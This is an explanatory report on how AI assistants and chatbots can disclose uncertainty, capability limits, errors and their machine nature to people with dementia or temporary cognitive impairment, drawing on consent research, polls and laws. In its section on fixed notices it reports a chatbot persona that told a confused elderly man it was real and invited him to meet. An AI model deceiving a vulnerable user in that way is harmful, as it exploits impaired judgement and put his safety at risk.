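# How AI systems should disclose their limits to cognitively vulnerable users

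## Which limits matter, and for which users

AI systems answer questions about symptoms, remind people to take their medicines and keep lonely people company. Many of their users are old, ill or forgetful. Disclosure is anything a system says or shows to tell users about its limits, such as a spoken "I'm not sure", small print under a chat window or an offer to ring a nurse. Most disclosure relies on the user noticing the message, understanding it and remembering it when it matters. Cognitively vulnerable users are people with reduced memory, attention, reasoning or judgement, whether lasting or temporary, from age, illness, medication or distress. They may not notice, understand or remember the message. The relevant research comes from medicine, dementia care ethics, human–robot interaction and machine learning.

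### Four limits in one exchange

Suppose Margaret, who has early dementia, lives alone with a voice assistant that plays a reminder to take her tablets at seven each evening. At ten past nine she asks it whether she has had her evening tablets, and it answers that she took them at seven. Its only evidence is a log entry recording that the reminder played and a voice replied "all right, dear".

Margaret's question is ordinary. Nursing-home staff in China, interviewed for *Formal caregivers’ knowledge, attitudes, and challenges in end-of-life care*, described residents who forget whether they have had a dose and ask for it again. Relatives interviewed for *Risk factors associated with home care safety for older people with dementia* described people taking the same medicine repeatedly. A wrong "yes" makes her miss a dose, and a wrong "no" may lead her to take two.

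Four things in the exchange call for disclosure. First, the answer is uncertain, because a reply to a reminder is weak evidence that Margaret took her tablets. Second, the question reaches a capability boundary, the line between what a system can do reliably and what it cannot do or should not attempt. The speaker cannot observe whether she takes a tablet, and it should not judge whether a second dose is safe. Third, if Margaret's daughter finds the tablets still in their compartment the next morning, an error has already been made and someone needs to be told, though Margaret may remember neither her question nor the reply. Fourth, when Margaret thanks the assistant for keeping an eye on her, she may believe that a person is at the other end, when the speaker is a machine and nobody was watching.

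These limits are worth separating because they last for different lengths of time. Uncertainty applies to one answer and ends if the daughter looks in the pillbox. A capability limit lasts until someone installs better equipment. An error can be disclosed only after it has happened, so the disclosure has to undo a belief or an action. The speaker is always a machine, although Margaret's understanding of this may come and go within an evening.

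Extending what a system can verify about someone's medication takes a lot of hardware. Basapur, Gellman and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Self-Medication Management System to Reduce Medication Errors*, tested a dispenser that reads doses from radio-tagged caps, recognises the patient's face, logs each dispensing and films the patient taking the tablet. All 35 pairs of patient and caregiver managed at least one dispensing. But the maker ran the study jointly with Rush University, in a clinic, and the patients only mimed swallowing a vitamin C tablet, so the study is weak evidence of how well the cameras would work in Margaret's kitchen.

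Cheaper designs rely on what the user says. *From Checking to Sensemaking* (2025) describes a reminder system that uses GPT-4 to ask a person with dementia follow-up questions about a task such as taking the morning pills, with caregivers involved in the checking. *A Collaborative Approach to Support Medication Management in Older Adults* (Mathur, Dhodapkar and colleagues, 2022) presents a voice "check-in" for people with milder impairment. *REMORA* (2026), a memory assistant, builds its records from speech the user has agreed to have captured, and links each record to the conversation it came from. The link helps show where an answer originated, but a record of Margaret saying she took her tablets doesn't prove that she took them.

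Her memory can also mislead in the other direction. As Basapur and colleagues explain, Alzheimer's disease severely impairs conscious recall but often spares the habit memory behind routines such as brushing teeth. Margaret may have taken the tablets out of habit and not remember it. An assistant that treats "I don't remember taking them" as "not taken" would then risk prompting her to take a double dose.

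### Who the users are

Mild cognitive impairment is decline beyond normal ageing that leaves everyday independence largely intact. Someone with it may forget appointments and names but still run a household. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts its prevalence at roughly 10–15% of people over 65, and cites estimates that between 10% and 40% of those affected progress to dementia each year. Even at the low end of that range, the settings a family chooses for a new device can soon be out of date.

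Dementia is a decline in memory, language or reasoning severe enough to interfere with everyday life. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), a paper on a medication robot, also uses loss of independence in daily activities as the threshold. Clinicians commonly describe three stages. In early dementia, a person can often follow a short conversation and live alone with some help, but forgets recent events and repeats questions. In moderate dementia, they need help with dressing, meals and medicines, and may be wrong about where they are or what year it is. In advanced dementia, they can say little and depend on others for nearly everything. If a system says "I can't be sure" aloud to Margaret now, she might understand it but forget it within five minutes. Later she may not follow it at all, and the system will have to disclose its limits to whoever looks after her.

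A diagnosis does not by itself establish whether someone has decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, appreciate and reason about a particular decision and to express a choice. Often there is also no diagnosis to consult. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that in primary care more than half of dementia diagnoses come only at the moderate or advanced stage. A system that adapts its disclosure only for users with a recorded dementia diagnosis will therefore miss many of the people the adaptation is meant to help.

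Other users are impaired only temporarily. Delirium, a fluctuating disturbance of attention and awareness, develops over hours or days, often after an infection, an operation or a change of medicines. Sedatives and opioids can blunt attention and memory in people with no underlying disease, and a high fever or low blood sugar can do the same. Someone in a panic or freshly bereaved may take in very little of what they are told. If a 40-year-old man asks a chatbot on his first night home from surgery whether he can take another painkiller, he is cognitively vulnerable until the drugs wear off.

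He is one reason age is a poor proxy. The other is that many older people have no cognitive impairment. Viranda and colleagues note how widely older adults differ in cognitive status and familiarity with technology. If 10–15 in every 100 people over 65 have mild cognitive impairment, and some more have dementia, most have neither, so a system that slows down and repeats itself for everyone over that age will mostly patronize people who understood the first time.

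*GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 10,404 labelled prompts and responses, counts a prompt as unsafe if its writer is identifiably an older adult and the request matches one of 50 risk types without any precaution, such as asking how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. Using age this way is defensible because age may be the only clue a chatbot gets, and a fall from a ladder does more damage at 80 than at 30, even to someone with a sharp mind. But this argument is about physical harm, and it applies less well to comprehension. The paper opens with the 2025 death of a 76-year-old man after a chatbot's invitation, and he was cognitively impaired as well as old. For deciding how to disclose limits, a user asking the same question three times in ten minutes is more useful evidence than the user's age.

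### The systems, and how many older people use them

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot answer health questions among many others, and their main problem is doubtful answers. Dedicated health tools, such as ChatGPT Health, invite users to share their medical records. A health label does not guarantee that a tool is more capable. AARP, the American association for older people, cites an independent evaluation in *Nature Medicine* in which ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 51.6% of the emergency scenarios tested.

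Voice assistants include Alexa, Siri and purpose-built agents. Viranda and colleagues built one that 80 older adults used in 473 sessions over three days. An assistant with no screen cannot show a written label, so any disclosure takes up speaking time. According to earlier research that Breithaupt and colleagues summarise, older people tend to see such assistants as either a "phantom friend" or a "box with information", and this view affects what they expect and how far they trust the assistant. Companion robots such as ElliQ, a talking tabletop device, are closer to the friend. Robot animals, the best known of which is the furry seal Paro, don't answer questions and so have no doubtful answers to disclose. The main concern with them is whether the user thinks the animal is alive.

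The figures below come from two recent American polls, which give a fair idea of how many older people use spoken and typed AI systems. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February, and *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June.

| Share of US adults who… | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65+ | Source |
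|---|---|---|---|
| ever use AI chatbots | 42% | 23% | Pew Research Center |
| read AI summaries in search results | 59% | 38% | Pew Research Center |
| have a smart speaker | 36% | 24% | Pew Research Center |
| use chatbots for medical advice | 17% | 11% | Pew Research Center |
| use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 32% | 17% | Kikuchi and colleagues |
| use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 4% | 2% | Pew Research Center |
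| use chatbots for companionship | 2% | 1% | Pew Research Center |

Chatbot use among people over 65 has roughly doubled in two years, from 12% in 2024, though the wording of the question changed. Differences in wording probably also explain much of the gap between the two health rows, since people who ask a chatbot to explain a lab result may not call that medical advice.

In February 2025, the University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging surveyed 2,883 people aged 50 to 97. It found that 51% had used a voice assistant in the past year, but only 14% had ever used a spoken or typed AI system for health information. In autumn 2025, AARP found that 35% of older adults had a home assistant. In February 2026, 41% of AI users over 50 told AARP that they had asked AI a health question, and 62% expected to do so within a year.

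In the Michigan poll, 92% of respondents also wanted to know whether information came from a person or from AI, and half were not confident that they could tell when AI-generated information was wrong. In the Pew Research Center survey, 14% of over-65s were not sure whether they ever read AI search summaries, which suggests that some people use these systems without knowing it.

None of the pollsters breaks the results down by cognitive status, and the Michigan and AARP samples represent people living in households, so they exclude care home residents. Pew Research Center counted robot vacuums but not robot companions. The number of people with dementia who use any of these systems is therefore unknown, and the polls probably describe the healthier part of the older population.

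### From detection to action

Whether a disclosure helps Margaret depends on six steps, any of which can fail. The system has to detect the limit and express it. Margaret then has to notice the disclosure, understand it, remember it for as long as she needs it and apply it to the tablets.

Disclosure can fail before the user asks anything. If a woman answers "all right, dear" to a seven o'clock reminder and the software stores this as "evening tablets: done", the record no longer shows any doubt about whether she took them. The system then can't detect that doubt when she asks at ten past nine.

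A system can also recognise a problem and answer as though it had not. Fan and colleagues asked ten models from 2025 to classify risky prompts from older users, then scored the same models' answers. Most of the models flagged at least 60% of the prompts when asked directly, yet the share of safe answers ranged from 22.6% to 89.8%, and the gap between recognising a risk and acting on it reached 50 points. Those risks lay in the user's situation, whereas Margaret's assistant would have to recognise a gap in its own evidence, but it could likewise fail to act on what it recognised. A system can also fail to express its limits, less obviously, by staying silent. *REMORA* offers unprompted cues only when they are likely to help, which spares the user many bad guesses, but if Margaret hears nothing at nine o'clock, she could take it to mean that all is well.

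Suppose the assistant tells Margaret, "You answered the reminder at seven, but I can't tell whether you took your tablets." She might miss the second half because the television is on and she turns away after "seven". She might hear the whole sentence but take the second half for politeness, the way people say "I may be wrong" when they are sure they are right. Or she might understand it fully but, by the time she reaches the kitchen, remember only that she asked about her tablets and got an answer.

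The last link is easy to overlook because a failure there can look like success. Margaret remembers that the assistant was unsure, but she has no idea what to do about it and takes the tablets to be on the safe side. Every earlier link held, yet the disclosure helped cause a double dose. "Look in tonight's compartment before you take anything" would have relied less on her memory and given her something to do. The assistant could also pass the question to her daughter, though the message could fail with her in similar ways. A caregiver is usually more reliable, but *Medicines management issues in dementia and coping strategies*, a systematic review, lists "forgetful caregiver" among the difficulties that people with dementia report.

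An example with made-up numbers shows why it matters which link is weak. If each of the six links holds nine times in ten, independently of the rest, the whole chain holds 53% of the time. If remembering drops to four in ten, the figure falls to 24%. Perfect detection and expression would then raise it only to 29%, while raising remembering to eight in ten would bring it to 47%. Real links are not independent, since a tired person is more likely to fail at several of them at once. Even so, developers have most control over the first two links, and with users like Margaret most of the loss may occur later. Calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often its answers are right, improves the information that enters the chain but doesn't determine how much of it gets through the later links.

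### Trust and reliance

The outcome is behaviour, which people's attitudes don't reliably predict. Margaret's trust is an attitude, the belief that the assistant is dependable. Her reliance is what she does because of what it told her, which here means taking the tablets or leaving them in the box.

Polling shows that people can trust AI health advice to a similar degree but rely on it differently. KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, surveyed people who had used AI for health advice in the past year. Of those with physical health questions, 69% trusted AI tools at least a fair amount to give reliable health information; for mental health the figure was 62%, a difference within the survey's margin of error. Yet 58% of the first group later followed up with a doctor or other provider, while 42% of the second followed up with a mental health professional. Following up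 is only a rough measure of reliance, because some questions need no doctor and some people go because the chatbot told them to. Cost and access also play a part, and 19% of these users said the price of seeing a provider was a major reason for turning to AI.

People also use systems they distrust. In the University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging, about three in ten of those who had used AI had very little or no trust in what it generates. Margaret may be one of them and still follow the assistant's instructions, because she has nobody else to ask at ten past nine.

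Disclosure should aim for appropriate reliance, meaning that users follow the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Lowering their trust is not enough to achieve this. If a warning frightened Margaret into ignoring the seven o'clock reminder to take her tablets, she would score well on a questionnaire about healthy scepticism but miss her tablets every night.

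## What people with cognitive impairment take in and remember

Before someone with Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, joins a drug trial, a researcher has to explain the risks and check how much the person understood. Consent researchers have therefore measured what people with dementia can say about a warning shortly after hearing it. Their experiments cover the middle of Margaret's chain, where she has to understand and remember a disclosure, but seldom the last step, where she acts on it.

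### Four abilities and a legal test

Researchers commonly divide decision-making capacity into four abilities. One of the best-known interviews for measuring them is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool. The interviewer explains a condition and its treatment, asks the person to describe both, and then talks through the choice. An adequate answer scores 2 points, a partly sufficient one scores 1, and an insufficient one scores 0. The table shows the version for treatment decisions, which takes 15 to 20 minutes. The averages come from *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, by Kato, Matsuoka and colleagues (2021), who interviewed 76 Japanese patients about an anti-dementia drug they were about to start.

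| Ability | What the person has to do | Possible score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Describe the condition, the treatment, and its benefits and risks | 0–6 | 3.5 |
| Appreciation | Accept that the information applies to them | 0–4 | 2.7 |
| Reasoning | Compare the options, foresee the effects on daily life and choose consistently | 0–8 | 3.7 |
| Expressing a choice | State a clear preference | 0–2 | 1.8 |

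Margaret would show understanding if she could say that the assistant can't see her take her tablets. She would show appreciation if she accepted that this was true of tonight's tablets, and reasoning if she worked out that checking the pillbox is safer than taking another dose. She can have one of these abilities without another. For example, she might repeat perfectly that the speaker has no camera and still believe that it watched her at seven.

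Kato and colleagues found that the ability to express a choice was the best preserved. The same patients averaged only 0.7 points out of 2 on the drug's benefits and risks. Many people who could barely describe what the drug might do to them could still say clearly whether they wanted it. A firm "all right, dear" from Margaret is therefore poor evidence that she has followed what she was just told.

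The interview has no total score or pass mark, so clinicians have to combine the results with what they know about the patient. Researchers who need a yes-or-no answer set their own thresholds, and the number of people who fall short depends a good deal on the threshold. In *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* (2001), 84% of 37 people with Alzheimer's disease fell short on at least one ability when the thresholds were based on normal scores, and 62% did when they were based on expert judgement.

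In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 treats memory as a separate part of capacity. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate the decision. "Use or weigh" roughly covers appreciation and reasoning. Retention has no separate MacArthur score, but a person who has forgotten the information will do badly on the questions about it.

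Under the Act, someone who can retain the information only for a short time may still have capacity. This makes sense when they decide on the spot with a doctor beside them. But Margaret could pass this test at ten past nine by explaining why she should check the pillbox, then forget the reason before she reaches the kitchen. The Act also counts a person as able to understand the information if they can follow an explanation suited to their circumstances, such as one that uses simple language or visual aids. It is less certain that such aids work for people with dementia than this wording might suggest.

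### Capacity in mild impairment

The capacity to consent can be impaired before dementia sets in. Jefferson, Lambe and colleagues asked 40 people with mild cognitive impairment to consider joining a hypothetical trial of a drug for memory decline that would involve brain scans, blood draws and a placebo group (*Decisional Capacity for Research Participation in Individuals with Mild Cognitive Impairment*, 2008). The researchers judged 16 of them incapable of consenting, according to Alzforum's *AD Research Participation* (2008). Those 16 were also less educated, so schooling may account for some of the difference.

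Dementia raises the proportion of people who cannot give informed consent. According to Alzforum, James Warner and colleagues at Imperial College London found that 76% of people with mild to moderate dementia could not give informed consent to a trial of ginkgo.

Results are better when the material is simpler and the questions are easier. Evans, Yorganci and colleagues (2020), in *Processes of consent in research for adults with impaired mental capacity*, summarise a study in which Buckles and colleagues gave 415 older people ten true-or-false questions about a low-risk project. Everyone with very mild dementia got at least eight right, as did 92% of those with mild dementia and 67% of those with moderate dementia. Guessing would produce a score that high only about one time in twenty. But recognising a true statement is easier than recalling it, and Margaret has to recall the disclosure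 without prompting.

"I can't see whether you took your tablets" is much closer to Buckles's material than to an explanation of a placebo-controlled trial. Margaret may well understand it when she hears it, but keeping it in mind is harder for her.

### Four attempts to improve consent

The largest gain came from a written summary that patients could keep in front of them while they answered questions. In *A memory and organizational aid improves Alzheimer disease research consent capacity*, Rubright, Sankar and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 80 people with Alzheimer's disease to ordinary consent, either alone or with the summary. The summary was written at an American sixth-grade reading level (about age eleven) and followed the order and headings of the full consent form. Three psychiatrists then read the interview transcripts, and a patient counted as capable of consenting if at least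 two of them agreed.

Of the patients with the sheet, 48% were judged capable, against 18% of those without it. Understanding improved, but appreciation and reasoning did not. The patients may have just been reading the answers aloud. That matters somewhat when the aim is valid consent to a risky drug, but less for Margaret's tablets, because the card has worked if she reads "look in tonight's compartment" from it and then looks. But since appreciation did not improve, she could read out a sentence about the assistant's limits without applying it to herself.

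Slides have had less success. In a trial that Evans and colleagues also summarise, Mittal and colleagues (2007) compared a slideshow with an enhanced printed form that a researcher read aloud. The 35 participants, 19 with Alzheimer's disease and 16 with mild cognitive impairment, understood about equally well either way, though the slides took less time. Understanding rose in both groups after the researcher explained the material again. Nobody received an ordinary consent form, so we can't tell from this trial whether either version improved on normal practice.

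Palmer, who had worked on that trial, then led a much larger one, reported in *Multimedia Aided Consent for Alzheimer's Disease Research* (Palmer, Harmell and colleagues, 2018). The researchers randomly assigned 114 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease and 134 comparison subjects to routine or enhanced consent for one of two hypothetical drug trials. In the enhanced version, a research assistant sat beside the participant at a laptop and played short clips, such as coloured balls coming out of a hat to illustrate randomisation. After each part, the participant had to explain it in their own words. If the explanation was wrong or incomplete, the assistant went over the material again, for up to three attempts.

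Of the 50 people with Alzheimer's disease who went through enhanced consent, 33 still had not fully explained at least one of the five main points by the third attempt, compared with 9 of the 64 comparison subjects. Participants then answered the same five questions again, without corrections. People with Alzheimer's disease averaged 6.0 out of 10 after enhanced consent, and 5.4 or 5.9 after routine consent, depending on which drug trial they had heard about. Their understanding, appreciation and reasoning did not differ significantly, in statistical terms, between enhanced and routine consent.

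*Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Early-Stage Alzheimer Patients* (Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 patients in Düsseldorf with 30 healthy controls. The patients scored lower on understanding, 5.08 against 5.50 out of 6, but not significantly lower on the other three abilities. Fourteen of the patients also saw a brain scan, a diagram of the drug's effect and the medicine in its box. They averaged 4.85 for understanding, compared with 5.27 for the 16 patients without these aids. The difference was not significant, but it gives no support to the aids. Patients who tried the aids before the study had all called them helpful, which is a good reason not to judge a disclosure by asking users whether they liked it.

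### Why the results conflict

The most likely explanation is that the sheet spared people from having to remember, whereas the clips were supposed to help them learn. Better teaching does little for people who quickly forget what they were taught. Palmer and colleagues suggest that people with even mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease may lose new information within seconds of turning their attention elsewhere. Patients studied by Kato and colleagues averaged 3.6 out of 50 on a story-recall test immediately after hearing the story and 0.8 after a delay.

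Research on schizophrenia suggests the same. People with schizophrenia often have trouble taking in new information but generally remember what they have learned. Evans and colleagues describe a trial in which a DVD improved their comprehension, and a South African study in which repeated explanation cut the share of patients below the cut-off from 55% to 7%. Very similar methods therefore seem to work for people who retain what they learn and fail for people who don't. However, none of these trials compared a sheet with a video in the same group of people with dementia, so this explanation remains untested.

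Small samples also account for some of the apparent conflict. Vossberg and colleagues calculate that their comparison had only a 37% chance of detecting a difference in understanding as large as the one they observed. Even the Palmer trial does not rule out a useful benefit. Among people with Alzheimer's disease, 46.0% counted as capable after enhanced consent and 31.3% after routine consent. A rough 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from 3 percentage points in favour of routine consent to 33 in favour of enhanced consent. This range includes the 30-point gain from the memory sheet, although the two teams defined "capable" differently.

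The Düsseldorf patients also had little room to improve. All 16 who saw no visual aids scored the maximum for appreciation. They had very mild symptoms, and more than half of the patients in the study were university graduates. The Japanese patients averaged 3.5 on the same six-point scale for understanding, so they might have had more to gain from aids. Vossberg and colleagues also suspect that a brain scan and a diagram used as aids were distracting or hard to follow.

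Multimedia improves comprehension more often in healthier participants, but not reliably. Palmer, Lanouette and Jeste (2012) reviewed 20 studies of multimedia consent, of which ten found significantly better comprehension. Only one of the 20, Mittal's, concerned Alzheimer's disease.

### Teach-back

Teach-back means asking a person to repeat information in their own words and then correcting what they missed. Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022), in *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, set out the procedure for clinicians. With a medication assistant it would go like this:

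1. The assistant gives one piece of information: it can't tell whether Margaret took her tablets, so she should look in tonight's compartment.
2. It makes clear that the check is on its own explanation, for instance by saying "I want to make sure I explained that properly." Seely and colleagues call this a framing statement, and it may spare people embarrassment.
3. It asks her to say in her own words what she is going to do.
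4. If she says "take my tablets", it corrects her and explains again, more simply.
5. It asks once more, and repeats the cycle until she has it right.

The fifth step needs a limit on how many times it is repeated. Clinicians can repeat it as often as they like because they can see when a patient is tired or upset. In the Palmer trial, two-thirds of the people with Alzheimer's disease still couldn't fully explain at least one point after three rounds, so an AI system without a limit might question some users indefinitely.

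Teach-back has a large immediate effect on understanding in people without cognitive impairment, but about half of it fades within days. *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020) followed 483 patients leaving a Dutch emergency department. After an ordinary discharge conversation, 49.0% had failed to grasp at least one part of the information, compared with 11.9% when a nurse added teach-back. When the researchers telephoned two to four days later, they found gaps in 53.1% of the ordinary group and 34.1% of the teach-back group, so the advantage had shrunk from 37 percentage points to 19.

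The study was not randomised, and the teach-back patients had just rehearsed their answers with the nurse, which probably inflated the first result. The researchers also excluded anyone with dementia or delirium. Evans and colleagues report an even stronger immediate effect in Sudore and colleagues' study of 208 hospital patients aged 50 or over. Only 28% understood everything in a simplified consent form the first time, but 98% did after repeated explanation and questioning. That study shows that repetition can greatly improve understanding among people who can retain each correction, but it provides little evidence about people who can't.

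The Dutch patients had most trouble with return precautions, the advice about which symptoms should bring them back to a doctor. With ordinary discharge, 41.3% of those who received this advice did not fully understand it, and doctors left it out of more than a third of conversations. A health chatbot's most important disclosures are often similar advice about what to watch for and when to stop asking the chatbot and call someone.

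People's answers to "do you understand?" are a weak guide to what they have understood, though asking is quicker than testing them. Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, gave 275 Romanian adults a description of a medical procedure and tested them on it. How well people thought they had understood correlated only moderately with their scores, at 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match. The participants' average age was 32, and nothing suggests they were cognitively impaired.

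Dementia can also damage the insight people need to say accurately whether they will remember something. In *Memory Awareness Influences Everyday Decision Making Capacity about Medication Management*, Cosentino, Metcalfe and colleagues assessed 42 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and, using clinical ratings, classed 55% as unaware of their memory loss. Such a person can sincerely say "yes, I'll remember." Others will say yes out of politeness or to end the conversation.

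Software can use teach-back more consistently than clinicians do. Seely and colleagues cite a study in which junior doctors believed they used it 60% of the time but used it only 2.5% of the time. A developer can program an assistant to ask users to explain the information in their own words every time the stakes are high, and can check the logs to see whether it did.

### Rules for a chatbot or robot

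The rules below are based on these findings. "Tested" means that someone tried the method in a conversation about consent or hospital discharge in which a person did the explaining. Applying even the best-supported rule to an AI system is therefore an extrapolation.

| Rule | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the disclosure in view until the user has acted on it | Tested on impaired people | With a summary sheet in hand, 48% counted as capable, against 18% without (Rubright and colleagues) |
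| When the user gets it wrong, explain again at once | Tested on impaired people | Scores rose after re-explanation in the trials by Mittal and by Palmer and colleagues, with no comparison group that went without it |
| Don't count on pictures or video to make a limit memorable | Tested on impaired people | No significant gain for Palmer and colleagues or Vossberg and colleagues |
| Let people try the system for a week, then explain its limits again | Tested on impaired people | Comprehension rose from 5 to 7 out of 10 after a try-out, with no comparison group (Evans and colleagues) |
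| Ask the user to say the point back, not whether they understood | Tested on others | Fewer gaps at discharge (Mahajan and colleagues); no significant gain in Alzheimer's disease when combined with video |
| After two or three failed attempts, stop and pass the question to a person | Inferred | 33 of 50 people still missed a point after three tries (Palmer and colleagues) |
| Give the whole disclosure every time the question comes up | Inferred | Almost nothing left of a story after a delay (Kato and colleagues) |
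| Give the safe action first, and only one at a time | Inferred | Poor scores for comparing options and foreseeing consequences (Kato and colleagues) |
| Calm an anxious user before explaining | Inferred | Patients with anxiety averaged 2.6 for understanding, others 3.8 (Kato and colleagues) |

The try-out comes from a Dutch study by Rikkert and colleagues, which included people with dementia, people with depression and people with neither. They could compare scores only for the 53 of 78 eligible patients who agreed to carry on, so the average may leave out people who found the experience confusing. A try-out still suits robots, because someone who has watched a robot fail to pick up a cup has seen its limit and may not need to remember a sentence about it.

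A speaker with no screen can't easily keep a disclosure in view the way a tablet can. Margaret's daughter could stick a card on the pillbox that reads "Is tonight's compartment empty? Then you've had them." Margaret would then not have to remember the words on her way from the living room. A mobile robot could go to the kitchen with her and show the same words on its display. Without either, the assistant could give her one instruction, ask her to call out when she reaches the pillbox, and only then give the next. All three ideas are guesses from the consent research, and someone would have to try them with people like her.

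Plain wording is almost certainly sensible, but its separate effect is unknown. The successful memory sheet was both simple and always available, and the trial could not separate the effects of the two. In *How do dementia researchers view support tools for informed consent procedures* (Wied, Poth and colleagues, 2020), 19 dementia researchers rated plain language and a person-centred attitude highest among eight supports, but these ratings are informed opinion and did not test whether the supports work.

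Repeating the full disclosure will irritate people who remember it, so the assistant should keep track of how many times it has given it. Margaret should get the same patient answer every time she asks about her tablets, without "as I said before". If she asks very often, that alone is a reason to contact her daughter.

### How daily use differs from consent

Consent to a trial is usually a single conversation about facts settled in advance. The researchers who made the memory sheet knew every risk it had to mention and could spend weeks on the wording. A chatbot user may ask about tablets, a rash and a letter from the bank within a few hours. The system's limits differ for each question, and it has to write each summary on the spot, with nobody checking it.

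Palmer and colleagues had a trained assistant beside each participant, ready to notice a puzzled look and replay a clip. Nobody is watching Margaret like this. Her AI assistant has only her words to go on, and it may not hear all of them if she is in the next room. The researchers also excluded people with very low scores on a standard memory and thinking test, and people whose physical or medical conditions would have interfered with the study.

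The Dutch nurses needed an average of 1 minute 39 seconds for teach-back, which is negligible once in a hospital visit. For someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day, it would add more than 16 minutes of quizzing. Chatbots therefore have to reserve teach-back for answers that could cause real harm, such as whether to take a second dose, and make most other disclosures without checking whether the user understood.

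Consent procedures also have a safe option when a person doesn't understand. The researcher can leave the person out of the trial or, where the law allows, ask a relative to decide for them. Margaret, by contrast, will either take the tablets or leave them at ten past nine, whether or not she has understood. A score showing that she lacked capacity would not determine what the assistant should tell her, and she would still deserve an honest answer in the simplest form she could use.

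Some dementia researchers have begun to move away from asking for consent only once. *Identifying Facilitators and Obstacles in Piloting Dementia Initiatives* (2026), a review of pilot projects, found five studies whose researchers advocated asking permission throughout a project or again at each new stage. Repeated requests are closer to daily chatbot use than a single request is, but they renew a person's agreement to take part and do not test what the person remembers of a warning.

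Daily repetition could help people whose habit memory is spared. Someone who hears "check the box first" every evening might come to do it without remembering who told them. That would be a reason to use short, identical wording for the few limits that never change. Repetition would not help with limits that vary from one answer to the next, and people can also learn to ignore a sentence they hear every day.

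## Fixed notices: legal duties and measured effects

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from New Jersey, set off to visit a woman he had been messaging on Facebook, who was actually a chatbot. He fell while rushing in the dark to catch a train, and died three days later. The chat carried a fixed notice, a warning or label that stays the same whatever the user asks. AI companies rely heavily on such notices, and lawmakers have begun to require them.

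### The notice in Wongbandue's chat

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) draws on a transcript that the retiree's family shared with Reuters of a conversation with "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta itself had created. The conversation began with the notice "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." The persona's first few messages pushed this notice off the screen. "AI" stayed under the persona's name in small type, but its picture had a blue check mark beside it, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic.

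Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife Linda had booked a dementia screening, but the first free appointment was three months away, so a system that looked for a diagnosis would have found none. It could have learned more from the chat, where he wrote that he'd had a stroke and was confused. He also asked repeatedly whether Billie was real. The chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a street address and a door code.

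The notice came too early. Wongbandue's first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error, and he had no reason then to wonder who was at the other end. When he did want to know, the notice was out of sight and the chatbot gave him a false answer. The wording was also ambiguous. "Messages are generated by AI" describes only the messages, so a confused reader could think a real woman was using software to write them.

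His daughter Julie thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not called itself real, though nobody can check that. His family tried hard to stop him that day, and Linda even hid his phone, but she suspected a robbery. They learned that Billie was a chatbot only when they opened his messages the next day, so nobody had told him plainly that there was no woman in New York.

Meta declined to comment on the death. Its internal rules for chatbot behaviour, more than 200 pages long, did not restrict bots from telling users they were real or proposing to meet them. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter tried Billie and other Meta personas, and they were still doing both.

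### What the law requires

The table sets out five rules from the European Union, California and New York, as their legislatures enacted them.

| Rule | Applies from | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | 2 February 2025 | Anyone who markets, deploys or uses an AI system | Do not exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation so as to distort behaviour and cause significant harm |
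| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people | Tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious |
| California AB 3030 | 1 January 2025 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices | Label AI-generated messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a human |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Say that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled |
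| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | Say that the user is not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours |

None of the five rules requires that the user understand the notice. Four regulate what the company shows or says. The fifth, Article 5(1)(b), concerns the effect on the person but does not require a notice.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It also gave makers of existing systems more time to start marking synthetic images, audio and text. It did not delay the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Goodwin's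 *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) adds that the transparency rules apply whatever the system's risk class.

Under an exception in Article 50, a provider need not tell people they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". A manufacturer could argue that a plastic speaker on a shelf is obviously a machine. Margaret, who thanks the speaker for keeping an eye on her, might then never hear a notice.

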